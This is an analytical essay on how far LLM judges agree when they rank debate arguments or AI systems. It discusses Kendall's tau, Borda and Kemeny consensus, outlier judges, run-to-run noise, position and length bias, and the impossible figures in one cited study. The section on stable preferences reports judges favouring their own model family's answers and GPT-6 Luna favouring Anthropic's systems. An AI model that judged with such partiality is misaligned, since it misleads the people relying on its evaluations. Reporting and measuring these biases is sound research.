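There is some evidence that LLM judges score the same arguments similarly. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (Miyaguchi and Johnston, 2026) analysed scores for 4,000 replies in simulated debates. The judges included six large models from 2024 and 2025: Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. They scored each reply from 0 to 1 on four criteria from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation: saying the right amount, saying what one has grounds for, keeping to the point and being clear. Correlations between the judges' scores ranged from roughly 0.65 to 0.91 on the first three criteria.

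These are correlations between scores (Pearson's *r*), so they can't be compared directly with the taus for StructDebate. If the scores followed a bell curve, they would correspond to taus between about 0.45 and 0.73, still clearly higher than 0.3. Seven judges based on a much smaller model, LLaMA-8B, had correlations of only 0.17 to 0.27 with the large ones, and their correlations with each other were hardly higher.

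The setup also differed from StructDebate in ways other than size. The judges had named criteria to apply, and the replies came from eight debating systems, including a simple baseline, so they may have varied more in quality than StructDebate's arguments. Models from the same company also agreed especially well, with an average correlation of 0.84 between the two Claude models.

*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* also found more agreement among larger models. When models compared replies to hateful posts for coherence, the mean kappa with Olmo2-32B was 0.72 for large models, 0.48 for medium ones and 0.44 for small ones. But larger models don't always agree more. In the study by Ocampo and colleagues, Command-R-104B was further from Llama-70B than Qwen2.5-7B was, although Command-R-104B has about fifteen times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-7B.

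### Why judges agree better about AI systems

LLM judges can agree far more closely in other work. *Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) used four large models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) to rank 23 AI systems by how well they answered 74 questions from Brazil's examinations for new human judges. These examinations require candidates to draft complete civil and criminal decisions. Kendall's W was 0.984, which for four judges means an average rho of 0.98. The average tau was 0.913, so on average two LLM judges ordered only about 4% of the pairs of systems differently.

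This figure should not reassure someone choosing a judge for a consultation, because a system's place in the ranking rests on its average score over 74 questions. If a judge is too harsh on one answer and too generous on another, the errors largely cancel. When a judge ranks a list of arguments once, each argument gets only one verdict, so an error in that verdict directly affects the ranking.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose one system's answers are really half a point better than another's, out of ten, and each judge's score for an answer has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. A judge comparing one answer from each system ranks the better system first 57% of the time, and two judges agree on the order 51% of the time, barely above chance. Averaging over 74 answers from each system divides the random error by √74, or about 8.6.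 Each judge then ranks the better system first 94% of the time, and two judges agree 88% of the time, although neither has become any better at judging a single answer.

The comparisons by Ocampo and colleagues lie somewhere in between. Each argument took part in about 22 comparisons, so one odd verdict mattered less than it would in a single list. This may partly explain why their two best models reached a tau of 0.63.

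Magis-Bench had two other advantages. The systems' average scores ranged from 1.82 to 6.97, so many pairs were easy to order. The judges also marked each answer against the official scheme, which lists the points an answer should contain and what each is worth. When GPT-5.2 was given this scheme before writing its answers, each of the four judges gave them an average of at least 9.87. A public consultation has no such list of correct points for people's arguments.

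Averaging does not always produce agreement. Han and Kim tested newer judges, again on answers from AI systems rather than on arguments. They took 4,000 contests from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two anonymous answers to their request and vote for the better one. Five LLM judges compared the same answers, which came from nine systems. Each system appeared in about 890 contests on average, far more than the 74 questions in Magis-Bench.

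The rankings still depended heavily on the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each reversed 2 of the 36 pairs of systems relative to the ranking from users' votes, for a tau of 0.89. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each reversed 6, for a tau of 0.67, and GPT-6 Luna reversed 15, for a tau of 0.17. Haiku and Luna must therefore have disagreed on at least 13 pairs, so the tau between them was at most 0.28, below the average in StructDebate. Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, and Han and Kim could not tell whether this setting or the model itself caused its low agreement with users.

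On single contests, Haiku's verdicts agreed only weakly with users' votes (kappa 0.27), but its ranking of the nine systems was close to theirs because averaging over many contests cancelled much of its error. Luna's errors did not cancel in this way because many of them went in the same direction, and more contests would only have measured that bias more precisely. On a scale where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, Luna scored Anthropic's systems 0.245 higher than the users did in contests with other companies' systems, while Haiku scored them 0.104 lower. Users had put the three Anthropic systems in the last three places, so a judge that favours them will order many pairs differently from the users.

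## Distance from the consensus ranking

The mean tau between judges does not show whether one judge disagrees with the rest or the judges split into two camps. Suppose five of six judges have a tau of 0.5 with one another, while the sixth produces rankings unrelated to theirs. The mean tau is then 0.33, close to the 0.337 for direct ranking in the StructDebate pools, but an organiser would still have five judges with fairly similar rankings.

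To show how far such a judge strays, Misra and colleagues report what can be called worst-case divergence, the distance from the consensus ranking to the judge that lies farthest from it. A consensus ranking is a single order computed from several judges' rankings. The calculation has four steps:

1. Combine the six judges' rankings of a debate into a consensus.
2. Measure each judge's swap distance to the consensus.
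3. Average each judge's distances over all the debates.
4. Report the largest of the six averages.

If *r_jd* is judge *j*'s ranking of debate *d*, *c_d* is the consensus for that debate and *M* is the number of debates, then

worst-case divergence = max over *j* of (1/*M*) Σ_d swap(*r_jd*, *c_d*).

### Borda and Kemeny aggregation

Misra and colleagues build the consensus in two ways. In Borda aggregation, the top argument in a judge's list of *n* arguments gets *n* − 1 points, the next gets *n* − 2, and so on down to zero for the last. Sorting the arguments by their total points from all the judges gives the consensus. In Kemeny aggregation, the consensus is the order with the smallest total swap distance to the judges' rankings.

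Take three judges who rank four arguments A B C D, B A C D and D C B A.

| Judge | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C | Points for D | Distance from B A C D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B C D | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | B A C D | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | D C B A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | | 5 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 6 |

The Borda totals and the Kemeny method both give the order B, A, C, D. Two of the three judges agree with this order on each of the six pairs, so its total distance from the judges' rankings is 6, and no other order has a lower total. The mean distance is 2 pairs out of 6, which suggests moderate agreement, but judge 3 reverses 5 of the 6 pairs.

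The two methods can also disagree. If three judges rank the arguments A B C D and two rank them B C D A, Kemeny returns A B C D, the majority's order. Borda puts B first, with twelve points to A's nine, because two judges rank A last while all five rank B first or second.

Kemeny is much harder to compute than Borda. Four arguments have only 24 possible orders, but forty have about 8 × 10⁴⁷, so programs often approximate the Kemeny consensus. Misra and colleagues used a greedy approximation, which builds a good order step by step but isn't guaranteed to find the best one. The choice between Borda and Kemeny barely affects their results. For direct ranking in the pools, the farthest judge is 204.2 pairs from the Borda consensus and 204.8 from the approximate Kemeny consensus.

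How far a judge's ranking can be from the consensus also depends on how much the consensus rule favours majorities. Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024), in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*, point out that if more than half of the rankings are identical, the Kemeny rule returns that ranking, whatever the others are. A hotel website that used the rule to combine rankings by price (weighted 60%), reviews (30%) and location (10%) would sort by price alone. A judge in the minority can therefore be as far as possible from the consensus, with every pair reversed.

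Lederer and colleagues favour a rule that minimises the sum of the squared distances, which heavily penalises one very large distance. For the three judges above, B C A D and B A D C tie under this rule. Either order is 2, 1 and 4 pairs from the three judges' rankings. Changing the rule alone raises the total distance from 6 to 7 but lowers the largest from 5 to 4. The squared rule still does not protect every minority. *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation* (2025), which describes both Borda and Kemeny as heavily majoritarian, gives a case in which the squared rule leaves one of the input rankings with no representation.

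### The StructDebate figures

The table gives the distance from the Borda consensus to the farthest judge, as a count of pairs and as a share of all pairs (780 in a pool, 190 in a debate). GRASP, the method Misra and colleagues propose, ranks arguments using a model's scores for how strongly each argument attacks each of the others.

| Method | Pools, pairs reversed | Share of 780 | Debates, pairs reversed | Share of 190 |
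|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ranking | 204.2 | 26% | 48.7 | 26% |
| Direct ranking with a definition | 3,597.2 | not possible | 90.1 | 47% |
| GRASP | 116.3 | 15% | 27.2 | 14% |

For direct ranking, the farthest judge reversed about a quarter of the pairs in both settings.

The middle row comes from a test in which the prompt defined a strong argument as one that withstands the attacks made on it in the debate. The row's figure for the pools, 3,597.2, cannot be right. Two orders of the same 40 arguments can differ on at most 780 pairs, so an average swap distance cannot exceed 780. The Kemeny figure, 3,574.2, is impossible for the same reason.

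The cause is unclear from the published numbers. Misra and colleagues cite this row as evidence that the farthest judge strays much further from the consensus when it has the definition, especially in the pools, but the claim has no support for the pools. The mean swap distance between two judges in the pools fell slightly with the definition, from 0.331 to 0.303, which points the other way. The 90.1 for the debates is possible and fits the very low average tau of 0.064 between judges in that test, but it still deserves some caution because it presumably came from the same calculation as the impossible value.

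GRASP reduced the farthest judge's distance from the consensus by 43% in the pools and 44% in the debates. Misra and colleagues describe that judge as roughly twice as close, though the ratio is nearer 1.8. They also present the result as a benefit beyond higher average agreement. However, the average distance between two judges fell by almost the same proportion, 43% in the pools and 46% in the debates, so the farthest judge moved closer along with the rest of the panel.

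### Did direct ranking have an outlier?

One of the six judges must be farthest from the consensus ranking, so being farthest does not make a judge an outlier. A better test is to compare that judge's distance with the distance expected for the farthest judge if there were no outlier. The calculation here is rough because it treats the judges' rankings as noisy copies of a shared order.

If all six judges agreed with each other equally well, at the average level for the pools, each would differ from the consensus on about 23% of pairs. If five agreed at a tau of 0.5 and the sixth was unrelated to them, as in the opening example, the sixth would differ on about 43%. The farthest judge differed on 26%, close to the figure for a panel without an outlier. So a single outlier probably did not cause the low average agreement in StructDebate, and dropping the farthest judge would not have solved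 the problem.

The judge farthest from the consensus also changed with the method. Misra and colleagues name the farthest judge only for the pools, where it was GPT-5.2 Chat for direct ranking and Llama 4 Scout for GRASP. With the definition in the prompt it was DeepSeek V3.2, but this result is based on the impossible figures. An organiser therefore can't rule out a model for all methods because it was far from the consensus under one.

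### Leaving the judge out of the consensus

StructDebate compares each judge's ranking with a consensus that includes that ranking, which makes the distance between them smaller. The effect is large with only six judges. If all six ranked at random, each would reverse about 36% of pairs relative to the Borda consensus, instead of the 50% expected for two unrelated rankings. The 26% for direct ranking is therefore only about 10 percentage points below chance.

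A leave-one-out consensus avoids this problem by comparing each judge with a ranking built from the others alone. The level expected by chance then returns to 50%. The method needs a reasonably large panel. In the worked example, leaving out judge 3 leaves two judges who disagree about A and B, so A B C D and B A C D are equally good as a consensus. Judge 3 disagrees with one of these rankings on 6 pairs and with the other on 5, or 5.5 on average. Leaving out judge 2 is worse, because the remaining two rankings are exact opposites and every order is an equally good consensus. With StructDebate's six judges, five would remain each time, an odd number, so the vote on any pair of arguments could not be tied.

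Researchers already use this method to compare models with people. In *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of how opinions change in deliberation, four people and a language model labelled the stance of 40 statements. The researchers held out one person at a time and checked whether that person's label or the model's was closer to the average of the other three people's labels. Of 160 comparisons, the model was closer in 36, the person was closer in 10, and 114 were ties. The model was thus at least as close to the centre of the group as a typical member, even though its labels were never included in the average.

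A judge's distance from a consensus is not comparable with its distance from another single judge, even when the consensus leaves that judge out. Averaging removes some of the individual judges' noise, so a judge tends to be closer to the consensus than to another judge. In the StructDebate pools, even the farthest judge reversed only 26% of pairs relative to the consensus, while two judges reversed 33% relative to each other on average.

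Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, measured the same effect with human raters. Five models scored answers to everyday questions in Indian languages for how well they met the requirements of the task. The same model scores had an average correlation of 0.418 with one human rater and 0.519 with the mean of three. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore hold out one rater and compare both that person and each model with the other two.

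*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar baseline for models that rate computer code and the text describing it. The paper compares each human rater with the median of the other raters, then tests whether the model agrees with the human ratings as closely as a held-out person does. On all three of its benchmarks, the models that earlier studies had reported as best fell short of this baseline overall. The equivalent for rankings of arguments would be to have several people rank the same list and measure each person's distance from the consensus of the others. A model's distance of 26% would be poor if people were typically at 10%, and quite good if they were at 30%.

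### Finding the worst debate and the worst-placed argument

Despite its name, worst-case divergence as Misra and colleagues compute it is an average over debates, so it can miss serious failures in individual debates. For example, a judge that is 10% from the consensus in 45 debates and 80% from it in the other five has an average of 17%. A second judge that is 20% away in every debate would be reported as farther from the consensus, even though only the first judge ever nearly reverses the ranking.

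The judge farthest from the consensus can also differ from debate to debate. If each of six judges is 40% away in a sixth of the debates and 10% away in the rest, every judge averages 15%, even though each debate may have one judge at 40%. An organiser running a single consultation would learn more by taking the farthest judge's distance in each debate and averaging across debates, which gives 40% in that case.

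Human raters can disagree much more about some items than others. He and colleagues analysed a set of ratings in which six people scored 400 commit messages, the short notes that programmers write to explain a change to code, on a scale from 0 to 4. The highest and lowest scores differed by at least two points for 45% to 50% of messages, depending on the criterion, while all six people gave the same score to some others. A single overall figure would hide this difference. For debates, the simplest remedy is to report each judge's largest distance from the consensus in any debate alongside its average distance. The largest distance tends to be greater across 250 debates than across 50 by chance alone, so studies of different sizes should compare a fixed percentile, such as the distance that a judge exceeds in 5% of debates.

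A swap distance can also look small when one argument has moved a long way. If a judge moves the top argument of 40 to the bottom but otherwise agrees with the consensus, it reverses 39 pairs, which is only 5% of the total. The person who wrote that argument would probably not consider this close agreement. It is therefore useful to report the largest displacement as well, which is the greatest difference between an argument's rank in the judge's list and its rank in the consensus, here 39 places.

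Misra and colleagues give an example of such movement from a pool of arguments about giving young people's votes more weight. One argument held that voting platforms based on blockchain, a tamper-resistant shared record, could handle unequal votes securely. Under direct ranking, Llama 4 Scout placed it 17th, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 placed it 20th, GPT-5.2 Chat and Gemini 3 Flash placed it 38th, and MiMo-V2-Flash placed it 39th. Although GPT-5.2 Chat was the farthest judge from the consensus on average, two other judges also put this argument at the bottom of the list, while the remaining three put it in the middle. The researchers picked the case to illustrate disagreement, so it doesn't show how common such gaps are.

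### Is the outlier wrong?

Some software treats distance from the panel as a fault. *LLM-FACETS* (2026), a framework for making language model evaluation more transparent, includes a jury tool that has several models score the same text and uses statistical outlier detection to find "rogue judges". Flagging outliers makes sense if there is one correct order and every judge estimates it with some error. Under a standard model of such errors, as Lederer and colleagues note, the Kemeny ranking is the most likely correct order, so the judge farthest from it is probably the least accurate. This reasoning fails if the judges apply different but defensible standards. For subjective criteria, He and colleagues argue that a single correct rating may not exist.

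A study of the Thai bar examination shows how a reasonable judge can become an outlier. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 language models grade 15 essay answers, using the same question, model answer and official grading rules. The examiners agreed with one another less (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.36) than did three leading models that the researchers studied more closely (0.77).

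Most of the examiners' disagreement came from three answers to one question. In each, the candidate reached the right conclusion but left out the legal provision that decided the case. Under the rules, a correct conclusion earns 0 or 1 point out of 10 if the reasoning is unusable and 7 or 8 if it is good, but they don't cover this omission. Examiner A gave the three answers 1, 1 and 2 points, while Examiners B and C gave them between 6 and 8.

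Of the 26 models, 22 gave these answers average scores in or near the range used by B and C. Three had averages between that range and A's scores, and one small model, GPT-5.4 Nano, came near A's scores with an average of 2.33. No model consistently graded as A did. The three leading models mentioned the missing provision every time but did not grade the reasoning as unusable because of it. Many of their scores were 5.5 or 6, which the rules class as acceptable rather than good, so they did not fully agree with B and C either.

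Any test based on distance from the group would single out examiner A. Akarajaradwong and colleagues calculated alpha for every possible panel of three drawn from the examiners and the three leading models. Alpha was at most 0.49 for panels that included A and at least 0.63 for the rest. But A was not a careless grader. Without the three disputed answers, the examiners' alpha rises to 0.73, close to the models' 0.79. Removing A would raise agreement by discarding a strict but consistent reading that the rule allows.

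The study covers only three disputed answers and three examiners, so it can't establish how many Thai examiners would side with A. It does show that a large panel of models can leave out a view that a qualified person holds. Adding more models of the same kind would only make A look more extreme. Choosing a model for its closeness to the human average would also favour B and C's reading, because they outnumber A.

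Researchers also use closeness to the panel to choose a single judge. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) studied what models do when a prompt assigns them two conflicting roles, such as buyer and seller. To choose a judge to label how each response dealt with the conflict, they compared five candidates on 120 responses. They scored each candidate by leave-one-out agreement, the share of responses on which it agreed with the majority of the other judges.

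| Judge | Agreement with the majority of the others |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% |
| Mistral Large | 68% |

Lee and colleagues chose DeepSeek as their main judge because it was near the centre of the panel. Mistral is the clear outlier, but this does not show that it labelled the responses worse, because the majority it was compared with consisted of other models. Two judges near the centre can still produce different results. DeepSeek and GLM differ by about two responses out of 120 on this measure, but when each labelled the full set of responses, DeepSeek labelled 35% of apparent compromises as leaning towards one of the two roles, and GLM labelled 54% that way.

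An organiser who finds an outlier should first run it again on the same list, since a noisy judge will produce a different ranking each time. If the distance persists, the organiser should read the arguments that the judge moved furthest from the consensus. If those arguments have nothing in common except their position in the prompt, that indicates a fault like the tendency to answer "B" that Ocampo and colleagues found in two models. If they share a feature, as the three Thai answers shared a missing provision, the judge is probably applying a different standard, and the organiser has to decide whether that standard suits the consultation.

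## Why the judges disagree

The six StructDebate judges ranked the same arguments under the same instructions, but their disagreement could have several causes that need different remedies. For example, running each judge several times reduces random noise but does not correct a model's consistent preference for one kind of argument.

A simple model of scoring helps to separate the causes. Suppose that on one run judge *j* in effect gives argument *i*

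score = *qᵢ* + *lⱼ* + *pᵢⱼ* + *e*.

Here *q* is the strength on which the judges agree, *l* is the judge's overall leniency, *p* is extra credit that this judge consistently gives to this argument, and *e* is noise that changes from run to run.

A ranking removes leniency, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the order unchanged. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), four judges scored the same answers out of ten, and their averages ranged from 7.64 to 9.58. Differences in leniency like this can't explain why two judges order arguments differently, so the disagreement must come from *p* or *e*.

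If the scores follow a bell curve, a tau between two judges corresponds to a correlation of sin(πτ/2) between their scores. The average tau of 0.337 in the StructDebate pools gives a correlation of about 0.5. Once leniency is removed, about half of the variation in a typical judge's scores therefore comes from *q* and the other half from *p* and *e* together. We can't tell from tau alone how that other half divides between stable preferences and noise. *q* is not necessarily quality, because it also includes errors that all the judges share, such as overrating long arguments.

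### Noise within one judge

Even at a temperature of 0, where a model always picks the most probable next token, it often gives different answers to the same prompt. The usual explanation is that cloud providers process many users' requests together, and the grouping changes the order in which chips add up long sums. A different order changes the rounding, which shifts the probabilities very slightly. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the shift can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

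Ayyagari measured the effect, but not its cause, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The main benchmark was Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user requests. For each request, each judge compared answers from ten AI systems with a fixed reference answer. Each judge repeated all 5,000 comparisons ten times at temperature 0.

The flip rate is the probability that two runs of the same judge give different verdicts on the same comparison. It ranged from 0.13% for Haiku on Arena-Hard to 9.71% for Sonnet 4.5 on AlpacaEval 2, a similar benchmark. Haiku's flip rate may be low partly because Ayyagari did not prevent the provider from returning stored answers to repeated requests. Gemini's flip rate on Arena-Hard was 4.94%, but all its flips came from 12.5% of the comparisons, on which two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

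On Arena-Hard, changing the judge reordered the ten systems much more than running the same judge again.

| Rankings compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs of systems reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs of one judge (averages for the four judges) | 0.90 to 0.98 | 1% to 5% |
| Gemini and Haiku | 0.87 | 7% |
| Haiku and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.78 | 11% |
| Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | 11% |
| Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 18% |
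| Haiku and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | 22% |
| Gemini and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | 29% |

The differences between judges are less certain than they appear in the table. With only ten systems, a tau of 0.42 is not statistically distinguishable from 0. A length limit also cut off about 13% of the Arena-Hard answers, and some judges may have penalised this more than others. On AlpacaEval 2, where the limit cut off few answers, the taus between judges ranged from 0.87 to 0.96.

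Each system's rank also rests on 500 comparisons, so much of the noise cancels out, as in Magis-Bench. If pairs of arguments in a single list flipped at the rates Ayyagari measured, two runs of one judge would disagree on at most about 10% of pairs, well below the 33% on which two StructDebate judges disagreed in the pools. But if most pairs were like the close comparisons on which Gemini gave inconsistent verdicts, two runs would disagree on about 40%, and noise alone could explain the StructDebate result.

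Running every judge twice on the same list would show whether noise alone explains the disagreement. If it does, a judge's second ranking will match its first no better than it matches another judge's.

### An unstated criterion

Judges may also disagree because the prompt doesn't define "strongest". Misra and colleagues tested this with a prompt that defined a strong argument as one that withstands attack, a quality they call "structural sufficiency". Under this definition, an argument should rise in the ranking if other arguments answer its attackers. They also told the judges to ignore truth, persuasiveness, style, length and their own agreement with the claim.

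| Measure | Pools, no definition | Pools, with definition | Debates, no definition | Debates, with definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.337 | 0.393 | 0.309 | 0.064 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.425 | 0.405 | 0.380 | 0.038 |
| Top-3 overlap | 0.385 | 0.208 | 0.410 | 0.251 |
| Top-5 overlap | 0.417 | 0.235 | 0.474 | 0.298 |

Agreement almost disappeared in the debates, possibly because the definition is hard to apply when the sides take turns. Nobody has answered the closing arguments, so one judge may count them as undefeated and rank them highest, while another may prefer early arguments that debaters defended in later turns.

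The rise in tau in the pools is not much of a success either, because rho fell slightly and the overlap between shortlists fell by nearly half. Two judges would produce roughly this pattern if each moved eight arguments of its own choosing to the top and left the other 32 in their input order. Tau and rho would then both be about 0.4, while the top-3 overlap would be close to chance. The judges may therefore have agreed mainly because they left many arguments in the order they received them. This is a guess, and the data for this condition may contain errors, because its consensus distances are impossible.

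Misra and colleagues reworded the prompt in two ways, one based on logic, impact and relevance and the other on fallacies and high stakes. Both rewordings lowered tau substantially but slightly raised some of the top-k overlaps.

In these tests, adding a definition or a list of criteria did not bring the six judges into agreement, but an unclear criterion may still contribute to their disagreement. Structural sufficiency is an unusual standard, and applying it to a pool of 40 arguments means considering 1,560 possible attacks of one argument on another. Both rewordings list several criteria without weights. A fairer test would use one familiar criterion, such as whether the premises support the conclusion, and illustrate it with a few strong and weak arguments. Even then, the judges might disagree. Ocampo and colleagues asked about one kind of quality at a time, and most of their models still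 agreed only moderately or weakly with Llama-70B.

There is some evidence that explicit criteria make a single judge more consistent. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had judges write their own marking criteria for each question before comparing answers. Contradictions between a judge's verdicts on the same pair of answers when their order was swapped fell by 16.1%, and the number of verdicts that would have to change to give a consistent ranking fell by 11.0%. But each judge wrote its own criteria, so the method could make every judge more consistent without making the judges agree more with each other.

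### Stable preferences of each model

The *p* in the formula covers anything that makes one judge consistently rank particular arguments higher or lower. Some of these preferences are unrelated to an argument's content.

The order in which a judge sees two answers can change its verdict. Feng and colleagues showed three small models 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% of pairs, Qwen3-4B on 44% and Llama 3 8B on 76%. Each judge saw each order only once, so these figures include some noise.

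Ayyagari's small test of two larger judges doesn't rule out position bias. Ayyagari reports none because reversing the answers hardly changed the flip rate (2.86% and 2.89% for Haiku), but that comparison can't reveal position bias. A judge that always picked the first answer would have a flip rate of 0 in both orders. Better evidence is that the same system won overall in both orders, but one of the two systems was clearly stronger, so only a large bias would have changed the winner.

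Position bias can also raise agreement between judges if several of them favour arguments near the start of the list and all receive the list in the same order. Shuffling the list separately for each judge would remove this effect.

**Length and style.** A shared preference for long answers can hide disagreement between judges. On AlpacaEval 2, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote answers about 43% shorter than those of Qwen3-235B, a model from Alibaba, and all three of Ayyagari's judges with complete data ranked Qwen higher. When Ayyagari kept only answers close in length to the reference answer, Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 preferred Opus, and the judges no longer agreed. StructDebate's instructions kept its arguments similar in length and style, so neither probably explains much of the disagreement there. Both could matter more in a public consultation, where one person might write a line and another three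 pages.

**The judge's model family.** On Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only judge to rank Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B. All three Claude judges ranked Qwen higher. This looks like self-preference, although answers cut off at the length limit may also have affected the ranking. Judges can also favour another company's models. In Han and Kim's study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna favoured systems from Anthropic.

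StructDebate would allow a direct test of whether judges favor arguments from their own model family, because OpenAI and Anthropic each supplied a writer and a judge. If GPT-5.2 Chat ranked OpenAI's arguments higher than the other judges did, that would suggest such a preference.

**Moral and political leanings.** Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash who was at fault in 1,000 personal conflicts described on Reddit. They chose the cases on which commenters disagreed most. Pairs of models gave the same verdict in 53% to 66% of cases before seeing each other's answers.

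Even the 66% agreement between Claude and GPT partly reflects chance. GPT found the writer blameless in 79% of cases and Claude in 56%, so by chance both would have reached that verdict in about 44% of cases. Gemini was the harshest of the three and blamed the writer in about a third of cases. The models also gave different reasons. GPT appealed to consent and personal boundaries about 17 percentage points more often than Gemini, which relied more on empathetic communication. Another Gemini model classified these reasons, so this comparison is less certain than the comparison of verdicts.

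Assigning blame is a different task from ranking arguments, but a judge that puts more weight on personal autonomy would plausibly also give higher ranks to arguments that appeal to it. In a debate on preventive detention, for example, this could raise the ranks of most arguments on one side.

Judges with different political leanings should disagree more about pairs of arguments from opposite sides than about pairs from the same side. A pool with 20 arguments on each side has 780 pairs, and 400 of them contain one argument from each side. If one judge ranks every argument for the motion above every argument against it, and another does the opposite, they will disagree on all 400 of those pairs, about half the total, even if they agree on the order within each side. Comparing swap distance for pairs from the same side with swap distance for pairs from opposite sides would therefore show whether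 political leanings matter. StructDebate labels every argument with its side, so the test needs no new calls to a model.

### Near-ties and questions that divide people

Noise and small preferences change a ranking most when the arguments are nearly equal in strength. In Ayyagari's example from AlpacaEval 2, Gemini gave Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B average win rates of 39.6% and 39.3%. Maverick ranked higher in six runs and lower in four.

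Feng and colleagues studied the same effect with two sets of answers to 650 questions. Each question in the easy set was answered by six models of very different ability, while in the hard set one model wrote all six answers. Judges were about three times as inconsistent on the hard set as on the easy one. Even the best judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, contradicted themselves on nearly a quarter of the hard pairs. People found the hard set harder too, taking 10.4 minutes per comparison, compared with 7.3 on the easy set.

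According to the scoring formula, doubling the differences in strength between StructDebate's arguments would raise the expected tau in the pools from 0.34 to about 0.59, if the judges' preferences and noise stayed the same. A low tau can therefore be due to small differences in strength between the arguments as much as to the judges, and a tau measured on one set of arguments may not carry over to another.

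Direct ranking doesn't let a judge declare a tie when two arguments are nearly equal. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) found that even judges allowed to declare a tie seldom do so on questions on which people disagree. The paper tested five models, all now old, in several roles. A model could answer the question, compare two short answers that argued for opposite sides, or score those answers one at a time. The table shows how often each model was neutral on 100 public controversies from the debate site ProCon.

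| Model | Neutral answer to the question | Tie between two answers | Equal scores for both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90% | 1% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 18% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 0.3% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 0.3% | 26% |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 13% | 30% |

A model that declines to take sides when a user asks about a controversy may pick a winner nearly every time it acts as a judge. The two behaviours can be consistent, because someone with no opinion on immigration policy can still find one essay about it better than another, and the judges' instructions were to assess helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth. But an organiser can't take a model's neutral answers in conversation as evidence that it will judge neutrally.

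In another test by Radharapu and colleagues, two models debated a question and a third judged the debate. Changing the debaters hardly changed how often a given judge called a tie. The researchers conclude that judges keep their initial stance whoever is debating. But a steady rate of ties doesn't show this, because a judge could call ties just as often and still choose different winners.

Near-ties and divisive questions need to be handled differently. If two arguments are about equally strong, a judge may rank them differently from run to run, and averaging several runs will show that they are close. When a question divides people because they hold different values, two judges may disagree even though each gives the same ranking every time, and more runs would only confirm the disagreement.

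### The load of a long list

A model that ranks 40 arguments in one answer decides the order of 780 pairs at once. It may choose the first few places carefully and the rest less carefully, or leave part of the list in its original order.

StructDebate can't show whether longer lists overload the judges and make them disagree more, because its shorter lists differ from its longer ones in other ways. The judges agreed slightly better on lists of 40 arguments than on lists of 20, the opposite of what overload would cause. But the 20-argument lists were debates with longer arguments, so both kinds of list had a similar amount of text. The arguments in a debate also respond to one another, which may make them harder to rank.

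A better test would be to draw ten arguments at random from a pool of 40 and have the judges rank only those. The ten arguments form 45 pairs, which the judges have already ordered in their full rankings. If the judges agree on more of these pairs when they rank the short list, the length of the full list contributes to their disagreement.

### An experiment to separate the causes

Several of these causes could be measured together. The same six judges would rank each of the 50 StructDebate pools in five different shuffled orders, twice per order, with stored answers switched off. This would take 3,000 calls, ten times as many as having each judge rank each pool once, but each call is short.

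Three comparisons would then separate the effects of noise, position and each model's preferences. The taus in the first two rows are invented, and the one in the third row is close to the StructDebate figure.

| Rankings compared | What can make them differ | Tau | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same judge, same input order | Noise | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Same judge, different input orders | Noise and position | 0.70 | 0.89 |
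| Different judges, different input orders | Noise, position and model preferences | 0.34 | 0.51 |

Subtracting the first correlation from 1, and each later one from the one above it, gives the share of variation due to each cause. In this example, noise accounts for about 1%, position for 10% and the models' own preferences for 38%, which leaves 51% that the judges share. An organiser with these results should shuffle the input and average over several orders, but would gain little from repeated runs with the same order. If the tau in the first row were also 0.34, nearly all the disagreement would be noise, and averaging repeated runs would remove much of it.

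The same data would also give the tau between different judges on the same input order. If it were higher than the tau in the last row, the judges would share a position bias, and studies that give every judge the arguments in the same order would overstate how much the judges agree.

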